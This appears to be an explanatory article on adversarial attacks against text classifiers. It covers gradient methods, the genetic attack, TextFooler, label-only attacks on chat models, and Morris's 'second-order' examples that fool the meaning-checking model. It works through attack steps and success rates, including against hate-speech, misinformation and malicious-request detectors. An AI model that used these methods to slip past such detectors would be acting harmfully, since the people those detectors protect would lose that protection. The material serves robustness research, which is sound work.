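# Second-order adversarial examples in NLP and text attacks guided by gradients and word embeddings

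## What "second-order" means for attacks on text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Researchers first studied such examples in image recognition, where a change too faint for people to see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Text classifiers have a similar weakness. Replacing a word or two of a film review with near-synonyms may make a model reverse its prediction of whether the review is positive or negative, even though a human reader would call it the same review.

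The term "second-order" has more than one meaning when applied to attacks on text. In one published sense, the altered text has also fooled a second model, which checks whether the meaning was preserved. In another, the attacker alters the sentence twice. A third sense, used mostly in work on images, comes from calculus and refers to second derivatives. Neither of the two text senses requires gradients. This continues to cause confusion because several well-known attacks on text do use gradients, and those attacks are first-order in the calculus sense.

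### A film review as numbers

A text classifier takes a string and returns a label. For the review "a deep and meaningful film", an example from *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), the label is either positive or negative. Usually the classifier first computes a probability that the review is positive, say 0.95, then returns positive if that probability is above one half and negative if it is below.

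The classifier first splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here the five words make five tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has 30,000 entries and "film" is number 4,812. The one-hot vector for "film" is a list of 30,000 numbers, all zero except for a 1 in position 4,812. One-hot vectors only identify the token, so "film" is exactly as far from "movie" as from "turnip". The model uses the one-hot vector to select a row from a table of learned numbers. This row is the token's embedding, the vector the model uses to represent it. An embedding commonly has 300 numbers. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings, so "film" and "movie" are close together.

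Our review is now 5 × 300 = 1,500 numbers, which the rest of the network turns into a prediction. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) describes the whole process for the two-class case. A function e maps the text x to a single vector e(x), and the prediction is the sign of w·e(x) + b, a weighted sum plus a constant. The function e can be arbitrarily complicated, but the last step uses a flat boundary in the space of vectors, and an attack succeeds when it moves e(x) across that boundary.

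The loss measures how wrong the model is on one input. For a positive review it is typically −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to "positive". At p = 0.95 the loss is about 0.05, at p = 0.5 it is 0.69, and at p = 0.05 it is 3.0. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker changes only the input to raise it.

The attacker uses the gradient to choose which changes to make. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each number in the input representation changes, so for this review it has 1,500 entries. If the entry for the seventeenth number in the embedding of "film" is 0.4, then raising that number by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.004. Backpropagation, a standard procedure, computes all 1,500 rates in one pass back through the network, whereas nudging each number separately would take 1,500 runs. But backpropagation requires access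 to the internals of the target model, which is the model in which the attacker tries to cause an error. An attack is white-box if it has access to the target model's parameters and gradients, and black-box if it can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

### Adversarial examples in images

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They tested a common assumption in computer vision that an image very close to a correctly classified image will get the same class. Given an image x, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r such that the network assigns l to x + r and every pixel stays in range. Because solving this exactly is hard, they instead minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) using the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS, where the constant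 c controls how strongly large perturbations are penalised. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original.

On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51 percent of them right. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero, so the direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size.

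Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation for why small changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no input value may change by more than ε, the most damaging perturbation changes every value by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n input values and weights of average magnitude m, the score shifts by ε·m·n, so the shift grows with the size of the image even though ε stays fixed. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007 the shift is 10.5, which is enormous for most classifiers. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel and the typical shift would be around 0.03.

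A neural network is no weighted sum, but near a given input one can approximate it by one, with the gradient in the role of the weights:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J(x)

Here J is the loss. The same reasoning then gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x))

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made one type of neural network misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. (A change of 0.25 is visible. They defended it on the ground that these digits are essentially ink or no ink, and that people read the altered ones without difficulty.)

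Near-linearity may not explain adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along straight lines through the input space and found more non-linear behaviour in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in random directions, the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts. The attack works in practice whether or not that explanation is right, because following the gradient still leads to inputs that harm the model's predictions.

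One step is crude, though, since the gradient at x describes the loss only near x. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇L(xᵗ)))

where L is again the loss, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which puts any pixel that has strayed too far from its original value back at the limit. With an overall limit of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2, a pixel can wander for as many steps as the attacker likes and still ends within 8 levels of where it began. (The name says "descent" because the attacker minimises the negative of the loss, which comes to climbing the loss.)

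Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, and called projected gradient descent the universal "first-order adversary". A first-order attack uses first derivatives, or slopes. They call an attacker "zero order" if it can evaluate the model on chosen inputs but gets no gradient. The evidence for the conjecture is experimental and comes from images, where the attacker can take a small step in any direction.

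A constraint is the rule that decides whether an altered input still counts as a valid version of the original. The pixel constraint for images is easy to check, by comparing the largest change to any pixel with ε. Small pixel changes are valid almost by definition. Common digital images store each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels and discards anything finer. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a classifier should therefore not respond differently when every pixel changes by less than that precision. The pixel constraint does exclude some valid changes, since a photograph of a panda rotated by two degrees still shows a panda even though many pixels change by a lot, but the changes it allows at small ε are rarely disputed.

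### Two obstacles in text

Neither the step nor the check carries over to words. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) explains that an attacker cannot compute gradients with respect to a discrete input and has no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) still gave the discreteness of text as the reason methods from computer vision do not transfer directly.

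The attacker can get a gradient with respect to the embeddings, as above, and apply the fast gradient sign method to them. Suppose embeddings have two numbers instead of 300, "film" is at (0.20, 0.70), "movie" is at (0.30, 0.60), and the signs of the gradient are plus and minus. With ε = 0.04, the attack moves "film" to (0.24, 0.66). In an image, such a step would produce a slightly different colour, but no word in the vocabulary has this new embedding, so nobody can type it into a review.

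One fix is to round the point to the nearest word. The point (0.24, 0.66) is nearer to "film" than to "movie", so rounding undoes the attack. With ε = 0.08, the point is (0.28, 0.62), and rounding gives "movie". The attack is easy in this toy example because "movie" lies exactly in the direction of the step. In 300 dimensions, nothing makes the gradient point toward a word, let alone a synonym, and a step long enough to round to something other than "film" may end up nearest to an unrelated word. The attacker also estimated the rise in the loss for the point before rounding, not for the word after it.

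In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) compared the text produced by six attacks on sentiment classifiers for restaurant and film reviews. Two of the attacks were versions of the fast gradient method with rounding to the nearest word. To make the comparison fair, they tuned the attacks to bring the classifiers down to about the same accuracy, then scored the resulting text. The two rounded gradient attacks tended to produce incoherent strings of words. Their output got sharply worse when the target accuracy dropped from the highest level to the next, which for the restaurant reviews meant from roughly 90 percent to 80. HotFlip and TextFooler, two attacks that replace one word at a time with another real word, generally kept the text more fluent and closer to the original.

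So attackers use the gradient in other ways. Some use it only to rank the words in a sentence by how much the prediction depends on them, then take replacements from a list. Others use it to estimate how a particular swap would change the loss, or work with weighted mixtures of words and choose actual words only at the end. Still others don't use gradients. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), for instance, describes a method that uses the model's outputs to find the important tokens, then edits them slightly.

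The other obstacle, which is harder to engineer away, is that a small change in wording can reverse the meaning. An obvious text counterpart to the pixel constraint is to count changed words. By that count, "a deep and meaningless film" is one word away from our review and "a profound and significant movie" is three words away, but the first is an insult and the second is a paraphrase. According to Xu and colleagues, a good adversarial image has to fool the classifier and look like the original. A good adversarial text must also read fluently and keep its original label, two conditions that small changes to an image mostly satisfy automatically. Without the label requirement, the task is trivial, since anyone can "attack" a sentiment classifier by changing "amazing" to "awful".

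Judging whether an altered text keeps its meaning is itself a language task, and many attacks use a second model for it. Typically this model turns both texts into vectors, and the constraint accepts the altered text if the vectors are close enough. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari base their theory on this setup. They call a text permitted if its vector in the second model, the proxy, lies within a distance η of the original's. The attacker searches the permitted texts for the one that moves the target model's vector the furthest. In this theory, an attack exploits changes that are small in the proxy but large in the target. Since text has no derivatives, they approximate the paraphrases around a given text by a smooth set of directions. To a first approximation, the largest possible movement is then η·√λ, where λ is the greatest ratio, over all those directions, of the squared movement in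 the target to the squared movement in the proxy. If λ = 25, a paraphrase at proxy distance 0.1 can move the target's vector by about 0.5.

The disagreement might come from an error in the proxy. If the proxy rates "a deep and meaningless film" as close to the original, that sentence falls inside the permitted region and counts as a paraphrase under the theory. Models that check text do make such errors. When Xu and colleagues tried a fine-tuned language model as an automatic judge of fluency, it rated some of the word salad as highly acceptable, and they had to find another measure.

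### Three senses of one word

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) named this failure. In what can be called the constraint sense, a second-order adversarial example is an altered text that passes the constraint even though its meaning has changed. If the checking model accepts "a deep and meaningless film" and the classifier then switches its prediction to negative, the error is the checking model's, not the classifier's.

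Zhang and colleagues use "second-order" in an unrelated sense, to describe testing a model in the neighbourhood of a sentence. In their example, the classifier's prediction for "a deep and meaningful film" stays the same when "movie" replaces "film", so the model would pass an ordinary test on this sentence. Their attack first alters the sentence, without having to preserve its meaning, and then tries the synonym swap on the result. If that one swap flips the prediction for a nearby sentence, the nearby sentence is a vulnerable example and counts against the model, even though it never appeared in the test set.

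In the usual mathematical sense, a second-order attack takes account of the curvature of the loss. The fast gradient sign method approximates the loss using only its slope, while a second-order method also includes how the slope changes, using the second derivatives that make up the Hessian matrix. In *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) apply the name to images altered in this way, and class the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent as first-order. They report that the second-order attacks are stronger. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018), however, second-order attacks were weaker than gradient-based ones in most of the experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

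| Sense | What comes twice | Who uses it | Does it need gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The models that can err: the classifier, and the model that checks meaning | Morris | No |
| Neighbourhood | The alteration: first of the test sentence, then by a synonym swap | Zhang and colleagues | No |
| Curvature | The differentiation: the attack uses second derivatives of the loss | Qian and colleagues, for images | Yes |

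Both published "second-order" attacks on text are black-box. Zhang and colleagues say this of theirs, and Morris marks his as black-box in its published configuration. Mądry and colleagues classify attacks by the order of the derivatives they use, and on that scale both attacks would be zero-order. Attacks on text that follow the gradient are first-order, however elaborate the search around them.

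A single case can still involve both senses. A white-box attack may use first derivatives to choose a replacement word and a similarity model to check that the sentence keeps its meaning. If the sentence passes this check even though its meaning has changed, the attack is first-order in the calculus sense, but the example it produces is second-order in the constraint sense.

People also sometimes use "second-order" loosely, for any attack on text guided by gradients or embeddings. None of the three definitions supports that. For example, an attack that looks up the neighbours of "film" in a table of embeddings and tries them one by one uses no derivatives, and it meets one of the other two definitions only if it also fools a checking model or alters the sentence beforehand.

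## The genetic attack and TextFooler, which search among neighbouring words

An attack that tries a word's neighbours one by one needs no gradient, because the embedding table supplies plausible replacements and the target model's output shows which of them harm its prediction. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) built a genetic algorithm on this idea. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which uses a simpler search. Both attacks need a table in which a word's neighbours are its synonyms, which ordinary embeddings do not provide.

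### Why "east" is next to "west"

Most embeddings come from statistics about which words appear in similar contexts, so antonyms can end up close together, just as synonyms do. For example, people describe hotels as expensive or inexpensive in almost the same sentences. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west". An attacker who chose replacements from these neighbours could change "expensive" to "cheaper" in a restaurant review. This would alter the review's meaning, so a change in the classifier's prediction would not necessarily be a mistake.

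Their remedy, counter-fitting, takes finished embeddings and moves them to agree with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance d between two words as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so d is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. It then minimises the sum of three penalties:

- for each antonym pair, max(0, 1 − d)
- for each synonym pair, d
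- for each pair that started out as close neighbours, max(0, d − d₀), where d₀ is their original distance

Suppose "expensive" and "inexpensive" start at a distance of 0.3. Their penalty is 0.7, and it falls to zero only once the vectors are at right angles. The last penalty stops the procedure from disrupting the rest of the table, and it also pulls nearby words along when a listed word moves.

With 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, the procedure took under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". These are much better, although "afford" is a verb, so replacing "expensive" with it would make a sentence ungrammatical.

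Mrkšić and colleagues also compared the embeddings with human rankings of word pairs by similarity in meaning. Counter-fitting raised the rank correlation from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for a stronger set of embeddings. The average human annotator reached 0.78. Counter-fitting corrected eight of the 17 pairs on which the stronger embeddings had made the worst errors. It did not correct the pair "dinner" and "breakfast", so an attack may still use one as a synonym for the other.

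### The genetic attack

Even with a good table, there are far too many combinations to try. *S-GBT* (2026), which proposes a defence, uses a common definition in which the attacker can keep each word or replace it with one of its k nearest neighbours within a fixed distance. If 20 words have 8 neighbours each, there are 9²⁰ possible sentences, or about 12 billion billion.

A genetic algorithm searches such a space by keeping a population of candidates, combining the better ones and adding random changes. The basic change in Alzantot and colleagues' attack goes like this:

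1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours and skipping articles and prepositions.
2. Look up its 8 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted GloVe table and discard any that are too far away.
3. Use a language model to rank the remaining words by how well they fit the surrounding text, and keep the best 4.
4. Query the target model with each of these, and keep the one that gives the highest probability to the wrong label the attacker wants.

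Suppose an attacker wants "a deep and meaningful film" classified as negative. The attack begins by making 60 altered copies, each with one such change. A copy's fitness is the probability of "negative" that the target model assigns it. If the target labels the fittest copy negative, the attack ends. Otherwise, that copy enters the next generation unchanged, and 59 children fill the remaining places. Each child has two parents, drawn at random with fitter copies more likely to be chosen, and takes each word from one of them, a step called crossover. For example, "a profound and meaningful film" and "a deep and meaningful movie" can produce "a profound and meaningful movie". The child is then mutated by applying the basic change once more. The attack stops after 20 generations if it has not succeeded, and by then it may have made roughly 5,000 queries for the swaps alone.

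Alzantot and colleagues tested the genetic attack on 1,000 film reviews from the IMDB dataset. The target model was an LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time, and its accuracy was 90 percent. The attack could change at most 20 percent of the words in a review. It succeeded on 97 percent of the reviews and changed 14.7 percent of the words on average. Applying the basic change repeatedly to a single copy, without a population, succeeded on only 52 percent of the reviews and changed 19 percent of the words, so the population is worth the extra computation.

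The other test used SNLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The attack could alter only the hypothesis and had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse. In one success, it changed "runner" to "racer" in "A runner wants to head for the finish line." It succeeded on 70 percent of 500 examples, changing 23 percent of the words. Hypotheses average nine words, and the 25 percent limit allows two changes at that length. Without the population, the attack never succeeded within the limit.

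### TextFooler

TextFooler first works out which words matter. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls:

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w)

F is the target model's probability for the correct label and X is the text. If deleting the word flips the prediction, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. Ranking the words this way takes one query per word, while a white-box attacker could get a similar ranking from the gradient.

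The attack then goes down the ranking, skipping stop words such as "the". For each word, it takes up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 from a counter-fitted table. It drops those with a different part of speech, which would rule out "afford" for "expensive". The Universal Sentence Encoder then scores how similar the text is before and after each swap, and the attack drops candidates that score below a threshold. The target model classifies the remaining candidates. If any flip the prediction, the attack returns the one among them that is most similar to the original. If none do, it keeps the swap that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

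Here is how that might go for the review from earlier. The probabilities and candidate words are invented.

| Step | Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | a deep and meaningful film | 0.95 |
| Delete "deep" | a and meaningful film | 0.86 |
| Delete "meaningful" | a deep and film | 0.70 |
| Delete "film" | a deep and meaningful | 0.93 |
| Replace "meaningful" | a deep and significant film | 0.81 |
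| Replace "meaningful" | a deep and purposeful film | 0.66 |
| Replace "deep" | a profound and purposeful film | 0.58 |
| Replace "deep" | a thorough and purposeful film | 0.41 |

The importance scores are 0.25 for "meaningful", 0.09 for "deep" and 0.02 for "film", so the attack starts with "meaningful". The part-of-speech check removes "meaningfully", and the similarity check removes "sizeable". Neither remaining candidate flips the prediction, so the attack keeps "purposeful", which lowers the original label's probability more than "significant" does. Replacing "deep" with "thorough" then brings that probability below one half, and the attack stops without changing "film".

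This search is greedy, since it never revisits a choice. "A profound and significant film" is a more natural paraphrase and might have scored 0.35, but TextFooler had discarded "significant" before it reached "deep". In the genetic attack, one candidate could contain "significant" and another "profound", and crossover could combine them.

In the paper's prose, the similarity check compares each candidate text with the original, but in its pseudocode, the check compares the candidate with the current text, which may already contain several swaps. Under the pseudocode, a series of small changes could add up to a large one without failing the check.

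Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 test examples from each of seven datasets. The strongest model they attacked was BERT, a language model trained first on large amounts of general text and then on a particular task.

| Dataset and task | BERT's accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, sentiment of single sentences about films | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
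| IMDB, sentiment of full film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp, sentiment of reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News, topic | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news detection | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI, entailment | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI (matched), entailment | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

Older models did worse. An LSTM's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.8 percent to 0.3 percent. The fake news detectors held up best because, although TextFooler easily got real articles classified as fake, getting fake ones classified as real was much harder.

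Most of the attack's power comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy was 68.3 percent on MR instead of 11.5, and 80.8 percent on AG's News instead of 12.5. The similarity check weakens the attack slightly but improves the text. Without it, accuracy on MR fell to 6.2 percent, but the attack replaced "place" in "melrose place" with "mise", where the full version had chosen "spot".

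Even with every check in place, TextFooler gets some sentences wrong. One became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". In another case, the premise is about a kid running, and TextFooler changes the hypothesis from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running". The premise no longer entails the hypothesis, because the kid might be a boy. If the target model switches to "neutral", it is right, but TextFooler counts the attack as a success and has produced a second-order example in the constraint sense.

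Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler clearly outperformed the genetic attack. On IMDB, TextFooler succeeded 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 97.0 percent for the genetic attack, and changed about a third as many words. On SNLI, the success rates were 95.8 and 70.0 percent. But the genetic attack's figures are the same as those in its original paper, where it attacked different target models and could change only a limited number of words. On SNLI it also had to produce one particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted for TextFooler. It is therefore unclear how much of TextFooler's lead comes from its better search.

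TextFooler can sometimes fool a classifier by replacing a single word. In their comparison of six attacks, Xu and colleagues found that one TextFooler replacement per text cut accuracy on short film reviews from 78.8 to 49.9 percent. On restaurant reviews of at most 50 words, accuracy fell by about 10 points. They suggest that restaurant reviewers use blunt words like "awful", which are easier to classify, while film reviews are more ambiguous. Their film classifier was also trained on far fewer examples, around 8,000 compared with 407,000 for the restaurant classifier.

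Training on examples generated by these attacks does not make models much more robust. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to the training set, and the retrained model classified almost all of them correctly but was no more robust to new attacks. Training on TextFooler's examples helped a little more, raising BERT's accuracy under attack on MR from 11.5 to 18.7 percent.

### Two tables of embeddings

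Although both attacks are embedding-guided, neither uses the target model's embeddings. Alzantot and colleagues note that their embedding table is independent of the one inside the target, even though both tables started from GloVe vectors. BERT has an entirely different table, for pieces of words, and TextFooler never uses it.

The attacks are black-box because the attacker's embedding table is separate from the target model's. Distance in the attacker's table is therefore evidence only about meaning, and the attacker has to query the target model to learn how a substitution affects the prediction. For example, "movie" may be the nearest neighbour of "film" and leave the prediction unchanged, while a more distant neighbour flips it.

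The rounded gradient attacks, by contrast, move the target's own embeddings. In Xu and colleagues' comparison they produced incoherent text, which may be partly due to the embeddings as well as the gradient, because those attacks used ordinary GloVe embeddings while TextFooler used counter-fitted ones. An attack can also combine gradients with counter-fitted embeddings. A2T, a white-box attack, ranks words by gradient and then takes synonyms from a counter-fitted table, much as TextFooler does.

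### Classifiers built from newer language models

TextFooler is still a standard test. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for models that classify text-labelled nodes in a network, uses it as its primary word-level attack because replacements written by a large language model can be too conspicuous.

Small language models trained as classifiers remain vulnerable. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) tests TextFooler and A2T on models that detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. Averaged over both attacks, the success rate was between 43 and 68 percent against Gemma 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and between 44 and 49 percent against BERT, which has 110 million, depending on the dataset. Gemma was more vulnerable on two of the three datasets, but the models differ in more than size, because the larger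 ones had most of their parameters frozen during training and BERT did not. When the paper concludes that larger models are more resilient, it means that an extra round of training on a related dataset increases the success rate less for them.

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, found the same tendency in misinformation classifiers. In a later revision, attacks on Gemma models were up to 27 percent more successful than attacks on BERT. This is the largest gap across a range of attacks, so it does not measure TextFooler alone.

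The contrary evidence is poor. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report that TextFooler fooled BERT on 45 of 48 inputs and never fooled Flan-T5, a later model from Google. But the task had only two possible answers, and BERT had classified just 48 percent of the unaltered inputs correctly and Flan-T5 just 35 percent. Both models performed at or below chance before the attack, so the results are a weak test of robustness.

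The genetic attack and TextFooler both rely on the model's output probabilities to measure whether a word swap helped, for example by lowering the probability of the original label from 0.95 to 0.81. If a large commercial model returns only a label, such as "positive", the output doesn't show any progress until the label flips. Some attacks work around this by changing many words at once until the label flips, then undoing as many changes as they can without flipping it back, which takes many queries.

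In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) still use the counter-fitted synonym table from 2016, but they get feedback by asking the model how confident it is. They prompt it for several guesses and a rating for each, from "Highest" to "Lowest", and convert the ratings into an approximate probability. Then they try synonyms for up to five words, keeping each swap that lowers the stated confidence. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two openly available chat models, they report higher success rates than the best earlier label-only attack, with fewer queries.

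Chat models can also give answers that are not on the list. Asked to choose among "Joy", "Love", "Anger" and a few others, a model may reply "Happy". Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* that existing attacks fail in this setting because they assume a fixed set of labels. Their method trains a substitute classifier with broader categories and attacks that instead. Against targets that included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, its highest success rate was 50.81 percent with one query per text. For chat models, though, they count any change of label as a success, which would include a change from "Joy" to "Happy" even though that is not much of an error. Refusals also complicate the count. *PivotAttack* (2026), a label-only attack tested on Qwen and Gemma models, leaves out the inputs that the models would not answer.

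The synonym table also limits TextFooler, which had the lowest success rate of five attacks on the malicious web request detector described in *WADBERT* (2026). The paper attributes this to weak substitutions produced by the nearest-neighbour search. This is to be expected, since Mrkšić and colleagues took their vocabulary from film and television subtitles, which contain few of the strings found in web requests.

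## Fooling the model that checks meaning

TextFooler accepted "a girl is running" as a rewrite of "a kid is running" because an altered text has to meet only two conditions. The target model must change its answer, and a similarity model must score the two texts as close enough. Morris writes this joint goal as

F(x) ≠ F(x′) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε

where x is the original text, x′ the altered one, F(x) the label that the target model gives x, S the similarity model and ε a threshold. Attackers pick ε by hand. According to Morris, TextFooler uses 0.5, and TextBugger, an attack that mixes synonyms with misspellings, uses 0.8.

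In his main example, the premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the classifier is 99.8 percent confident that it entails "Two men are sitting down". When the hypothesis becomes "Two women are standing down", the classifier switches to contradiction, with 99.9 percent confidence. The Universal Sentence Encoder still gives the two hypotheses a similarity of 0.93. The altered text meets both conditions under either threshold, so an attack would report an error by the classifier. But the classifier is right, because the premise describes men sitting, and the encoder is wrong to rate the two hypotheses as so similar.

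Morris contrasts these second-order examples with "first-order" ones, which fool the classifier and actually preserve the original text's meaning. The terms do not refer to derivatives. A text that fools S, the model that checks meaning, is second-order even if it doesn't change the classifier's prediction.

According to Morris, attacks that only misspell words avoid the problem because they limit the number of changed characters, which can be counted without a model.

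### An attack on the similarity model

Morris attacks a similarity model directly to find out how easily it can be fooled. To be certain that the meaning of a text has changed without using another model to check, he replaces words with their antonyms from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. The attack succeeds if it changes at least three words and S still scores the result at ε or above.

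Some restrictions keep the text readable. The attack never changes the same word twice, leaves stop words alone, and in entailment tasks edits only the hypothesis. It also rejects a swap if GPT-2, a language model, gives the new word a log-probability at least 2 lower than the old word's, which makes it at least seven times less likely in that position. Few combinations of antonyms meet all these restrictions, so the attack uses beam search, which keeps several partly altered sentences at each step, whereas TextFooler keeps one.

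How often the antonym attack succeeds depends on ε, and the same ε can be strict for one similarity model and loose for another. Morris therefore varies ε and, at each value, runs both the antonym attack on S and an ordinary synonym attack on the classifier. The synonym attack swaps in WordNet synonyms under the same GPT-2 filter and uses S as its constraint. He plots the success rate of the synonym attack against that of the antonym attack and calls the result the constraint robustness curve.

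When ε is very strict, neither attack succeeds. As ε loosens, a good similarity model accepts many synonym swaps before it accepts antonym swaps, so the curve rises steeply before moving right. A poor model accepts both at the same time or antonym swaps first.

The Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic, or ACCS, turns the curve into one number. It is the area under the curve divided by the area of the rectangle around it, whose sides are the highest success rates the two attacks ever reach. In Morris's toy case, the synonym attack reaches at most 0.7, the antonym attack at most 0.3, and the area under the curve is 0.105:

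ACCS = 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5

Morris modelled this on the ROC curve, a standard way to compare classifiers whose scores use different scales. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5 under an ROC curve, but Morris says that a naive constraint would have an ACCS of 0. That depends on how one draws the curve. If a constraint gave every pair of texts the same score, the curve would have only two points, one with no successes and one with both attacks at their maximum, and a straight line between them would also give 0.5. It is therefore hard to say how bad a low ACCS is, although a higher score is still better.

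### The Universal Sentence Encoder against BERTScore

Morris tested the Universal Sentence Encoder, which gives each text a single vector, against BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token using vectors that depend on each token's context. He used nine classifiers, training BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT, separately on SNLI, SST-2 (short film-review phrases) and Rotten Tomatoes (called MR above). Each attack ran on 100 test examples.

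| Dataset | Classifier | ACCS, BERTScore | ACCS, Universal Sentence Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 0.590 | 0.730 |
| SNLI | ALBERT | 0.569 | 0.678 |
| SNLI | DistilBERT | 0.575 | 0.721 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 0.290 | 0.423 |
| SST-2 | ALBERT | 0.407 | 0.464 |
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 0.405 | 0.511 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.382 | 0.383 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | ALBERT | 0.388 | 0.427 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.448 | 0.466 |

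The encoder outperforms BERTScore in all nine comparisons. The gap is clear on SNLI but tiny on Rotten Tomatoes, where a difference of 0.001 with BERT is too small to be meaningful on samples of 100. In the abstract, Morris calls the encoder "effective" and BERTScore "nearly ineffectual", but in the discussion he says that neither scored especially high, which fits the table better.

Morris's appendix complicates the ranking, because the better model depends on the dataset. He measured how well each model's scores separate paraphrases from non-paraphrases, using the area under an ordinary ROC curve, which is the chance that a random paraphrase scores higher than a random non-paraphrase. On pairs of questions from Quora, the encoder's area was 0.827 and BERTScore's was 0.764. BERTScore did better on PAWS, where the non-paraphrases share nearly all their words with the original, by 0.662 to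 0.608. It also did better on Adversarial SNLI, by 0.710 to 0.635. Morris made that dataset by replacing 10 to 50 percent of the words in 1,000 hypotheses with synonyms or antonyms.

PAWS and Adversarial SNLI look more like the output of a word-swapping attack than the Quora questions do, which suggests that BERTScore would be the better constraint. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at detecting changes of one or two words and that the encoder is better at detecting larger ones. If so, the result depends on his requiring three antonyms. TextFooler changes fewer than two words of an SNLI hypothesis on average, so BERTScore might be the safer choice there.

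BERTScore also tends to give lower scores than the encoder, and Morris thinks a threshold of 0.8 for the encoder might correspond to about 0.5 for BERTScore. The curve is supposed to make such differences irrelevant, but he varied the threshold ε over the same range for both models, from 0.75 to 1 on SNLI and Rotten Tomatoes and from 0.5 to 1 on SST-2. These ranges may have left out part of BERTScore's useful range.

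### Antonyms that cancel

The method relies on the assumption that antonym swaps change a text's meaning and synonym swaps preserve it. One of Morris's examples is a review that begins "however it may please those who love movies that blare with pop songs" and ends with young science fiction fans stomping away in disgust. The antonym attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old". The encoder scored the result at 0.92, and Morris counts it as a second-order example.

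The first two swaps largely cancel each other out, though, because a film that displeases people who hate pop songs is much the same as one that pleases people who love them. Only "old" clearly changes what the sentence claims. Swapping in three antonyms therefore doesn't guarantee a large change in meaning, and the encoder's high score is less wrong than it seems.

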